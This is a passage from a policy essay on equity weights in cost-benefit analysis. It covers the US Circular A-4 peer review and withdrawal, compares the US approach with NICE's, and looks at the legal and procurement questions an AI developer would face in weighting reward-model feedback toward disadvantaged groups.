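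Even so, Acland recommends limiting the weights to between 0.2 and 5. Without limits, effects on the poorest households could outweigh effects on everyone else and discredit the method. Acland admits that the limits are arbitrary and that economists know little about the value of a dollar at incomes outside the range these limits cover.

The weights are also harder to calculate than they appear from the formula. An analyst who uses income before taxes and benefits gives poor households too much weight, because their spendable income is higher than that. Ignoring household size also biases the weights. Acland has developed corrections for these problems and believes many agencies could apply them. While working at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, Acland helped produce the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules and notices.

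### The peer reviewers' objections

OMB asked nine outside experts to review the draft. One of them, Blomquist (2025), later compared all nine reviews in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* and concluded that all but one wanted the conventional, unweighted estimate to remain the primary analysis. The exception, Christina Romer, wanted agencies to report costs and benefits by income group before applying any weights, but did not explicitly say that the unweighted estimate should remain primary.

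Few of the reviewers rejected weights completely. Kenneth Gillingham strongly supported allowing them in a secondary analysis. Cary Coglianese also accepted them as a supplement but found the draft too permissive. Scott Farrow thought the draft had not justified the value of 1.4. Joseph Aldy warned that a single weighted total could make it impossible to see whether a regulation's benefits exceeded its costs for the poorest households.

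Others objected to the role that weights would give government economists. Joseph Cordes wanted agencies to present effects on different groups separately from the total, as tax policy analysts do, and to leave the weighting to decision-makers and the political process. Blomquist feared that weights in the primary analysis would push agency economists towards "team playing" and away from scientific objectivity. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), Cordes still argues that the old guidance needed updating.

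W. Kip Viscusi wanted to remove the section on weights. He argued that the formula reflected the administration's values, not necessarily society's, and predicted that a later administration would drop it.

Viscusi also thought that using equity weights to choose regulations was an inefficient way to help poor people. Suppose a regulation provides a $30 benefit to a household with an income of $25,000 and imposes a $100 cost on a household with the median income of $75,000. The poorer household's weight is about 4.7, so its benefit counts as $140 and the regulation passes. A direct payment of $50 from the richer household to the poorer one would leave both better off than the regulation does. The objection is strong if the government can make such payments, but the agency that writes the regulation usually can't.

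A more technical objection concerns risks to life, which account for a large share of the benefits of US regulation. Agencies use the same value for preventing a death whatever the victim's income, although richer people would pay more to reduce their own risk. Aldy and Viscusi both pointed out that this practice already favours the poor, so adding weights would count the same concern twice. In the final version, OMB told agencies not to weight these values, on the assumption that the amount people would pay to avoid a risk rises with income at the same rate as the value of a dollar to them falls.

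The two effects cancel only if their exponents match. If willingness to pay rises in direct proportion to income, a household at half the median income would pay half as much as the median household to avoid the same risk. A weight of 2.6 would raise that amount to about 1.3 times the median household's value, whereas agencies use the same value for both. Viscusi argued that the evidence did not support the exact match that OMB had assumed.

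### Withdrawal

The new circular applied to proposed regulations from 1 March 2024 and to other final regulations from 1 January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB did so in February. Agencies could therefore use the weights in proposed regulations for less than a year.

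The clause that ended the weights revoked the whole document, which had also changed how agencies value future benefits and effects outside the United States. It included no reason specific to the weights. The withdrawal is evidence that the weights lacked lasting political support, but it is weak evidence about whether 1.4 was a reasonable estimate.

OMB had put the same formula in Circular A-94, a companion document on federal spending. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) noted in May that this circular had not been rescinded. The draft regulatory circular had received 4,492 public comments, while the draft of A-94 had received only 50. Robinson suggests that regulations attract more attention because they impose direct costs on businesses, which then contest them. If so, how long a weight lasts may depend partly on how many people notice it.

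### Why the two bodies decided differently

For the American weights, OMB needed to know only how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises, and it could draw on evidence about saving, insurance and other behaviour. NICE would have had to decide how much more a healthy year matters when it goes to someone in a deprived area. Because QALYs already measure health directly, NICE could not present equity weights as a correction for the value of money.

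The American evidence was also more consistent. The range that Acland cites gives weights between 2.3 and 4 for a household at half the median income, while the two values of ε in the exa-cel case gave weights of 1.7 and 5.6. But closer agreement among economists did not save the American formula, and OMB's own reviewers doubted that its estimate was ready for primary use.

NICE could also reject weights and still take inequality into account, because its committees could adjust the acceptable cost. The US reviewers similarly wanted analysts to report who gains and who loses, and officials to decide how much that matters. In both countries, publishing results by group had much more support than combining them with a weight.

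NICE worried that equity weights would be hard to change, yet the President removed the American ones with a single clause. The same policy could have both problems, because an agency may hesitate to revise a weight every time a new survey appears, and a new government can quickly abolish it.

### What an AI developer would face

Neither NICE's manual nor OMB's guidance applies to a private developer choosing weights for a reward model. Data protection law, discrimination law and government purchasing rules might apply, but all three have been changing quickly. The rules described here were in place at the end of 2025, and a developer would need to check for later amendments.

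To give an ethnic or religious group a direct weight, a developer must know who belongs to it. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which a developer can use only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. These limits may still apply if the developer guesses the group from someone's dialect or questions, because the EU's highest court has held that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can also be protected.

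The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a further exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. UK law allows organisations to use some sensitive data to monitor equality between groups, but not to make decisions about particular people. The United States has no general federal equivalent of these laws, although some states restrict the use of sensitive data.

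A developer can reduce the problem by asking only paid raters for this information, with their consent, because training on weighted feedback from raters does not require a label for every user. The developer still needs information about some users, or a separate panel of volunteers, to check whether the finished system serves each group well.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits service providers from treating people less favourably because of characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability. It also restricts neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the provider can justify them. The Act allows providers to take proportionate steps to overcome a group's disadvantage. A developer relying on this provision to use an equity weight would need evidence of the disadvantage and a reason to think the weight was no larger than necessary.

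EU law similarly bans discrimination but allows some positive action. Its bans cover race and sex in the supply of goods and services, and member states' own laws may go further. The EU's highest court has rejected hiring rules that give one group automatic and unconditional priority. Those cases didn't involve chatbots, but they suggest that a court would be more sceptical of a fixed weight that stays in force after the disadvantage has gone.

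In the US, the law depends heavily on what the AI system does. Federal law forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, so group weights would be particularly risky in a hiring tool. A separate law prohibits racial discrimination in private contracts. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions, which made explicit racial preferences harder to defend more generally.

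In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another. This makes federal action against an unweighted average less likely, even if the average serves a minority badly. Private lawsuits and state laws remain possible.

It is unclear how courts would treat a weight that influences training but never determines how the system treats an identified user. The developer could argue that everyone uses the same policy. An opponent could reply that the developer deliberately made that policy worse for one group to improve it for another. The developer's argument would be harder to make if the system also recognised a user's group and changed its answers accordingly.

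In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. OMB issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

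The order applies only to federal purchases and does not ban equity weights in other products, but it matters to a company that wants to sell the same model to the government and the public. Officials might well see extra weight for a racial group as an ideological judgement. They would have less reason to object if a developer fixed a high error rate on questions in a particular dialect, since more accurate answers serve the truth-seeking principle. The order allows vendors to show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. A developer that disclosed its equity weights would be easier to trust, but would also give officials the evidence they needed to reject the model.

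### Labels, neighbourhoods and levels of benefit

The choice of what to weight affects how exposed a developer is to these challenges.

| Basis of the weight | Data the developer needs | Likely challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Group label, such as ethnicity or religion | Sensitive data about raters | Unequal treatment on protected grounds |
| Neighbourhood deprivation | Postcodes or similar data | Poor targeting, or a disguised group preference |
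| Each person's level of benefit | A reliable measure for each person | Errors, manipulation and disputes about the scale |

Weights based on group labels are the most exposed to legal challenge. Weighting by deprivation is usually safer, since poverty is not a protected characteristic under the UK's Equality Act or the main federal discrimination laws in the US. NICE prefers neighbourhood deprivation for its analyses because the data are widely available and an analyst can work it out from a postcode. But relying on postcodes makes the measure imprecise, since a well-off person in a poor area would receive extra weight and a poor person in a rich area would not. NICE also warns that it can miss inequalities affecting particular ethnic minorities or disabled people. Because deprivation correlates with ethnicity, an opponent might claim that a developer had chosen it as a substitute for ethnicity.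 NICE's refusal to weight QALYs by neighbourhood shows that avoiding protected characteristics is not enough to satisfy a public body.

A weight based on each person's level of benefit has the best precedent in NICE's rules, because the severity weight works similarly. A benefit-based weight applies to anyone who is badly enough off, so the developer doesn't need to ask about ethnicity but does need to measure each person's benefit, which is much harder than recording a postcode. A developer that uses group averages instead is in the same position as the company that submitted exa-cel.

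Even an individual measure can produce unequal results between protected groups, so it can still be challenged as indirect discrimination. But the developer can give everyone the same reason for it, which is that a person's gains count for more while the system serves that person badly.

### Publishing ε

A developer that publishes its ε is easy to criticize because others can calculate whose benefits count for less and by how much, as Viscusi did with the American formula. Training on pooled feedback attracts less attention because nobody has to announce a weight. That makes the average easier to keep, but no easier to justify to a badly served group that asks why its interests count for so little. The reason may be that the group supplied fewer comparisons.

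NICE's 2026 manual states that the credibility of its guidance depends on the transparency of its committees' decisions, and NICE requires the committees to explain their reasoning. By this standard, its approach to inequality is only partly transparent. In the exa-cel case, readers can see the arguments but not the size of the adjustment.

Publishing an equity weight doesn't by itself give an organization the right to choose it. NICE has legal duties concerning health inequality, consults the public and allows appeals. OMB answers to an elected president, which gave it the authority to adopt weights and later to remove them. A technology company has the right to design its product, but no comparable mandate to decide how much one group of the public should give up for another. Using the median from the English or Dutch survey would not supply that mandate, because respondents were answering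 questions about healthcare.

A developer could narrow the gap by leaving the choice to a customer that does have a mandate. A public hospital, for instance, could choose between several versions of an assistant after seeing how each serves different groups of patients. For a consumer product, an independent panel could make the choice and publish its reasons. The developer could commit in advance to following the panel's choice or explaining why it had not.

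Neither arrangement requires agreement on an exact ε. In the three-policy example, a panel could defend policy Q by stating what each group would gain or lose under P or R instead. Choosing Q implies only that ε lies between about 0.7 and 22.5, and the panel could publish that range with its decision. People who disagreed could then dispute a specific trade-off, and the developer could change the policy without first proving that the old value of ε was wrong.
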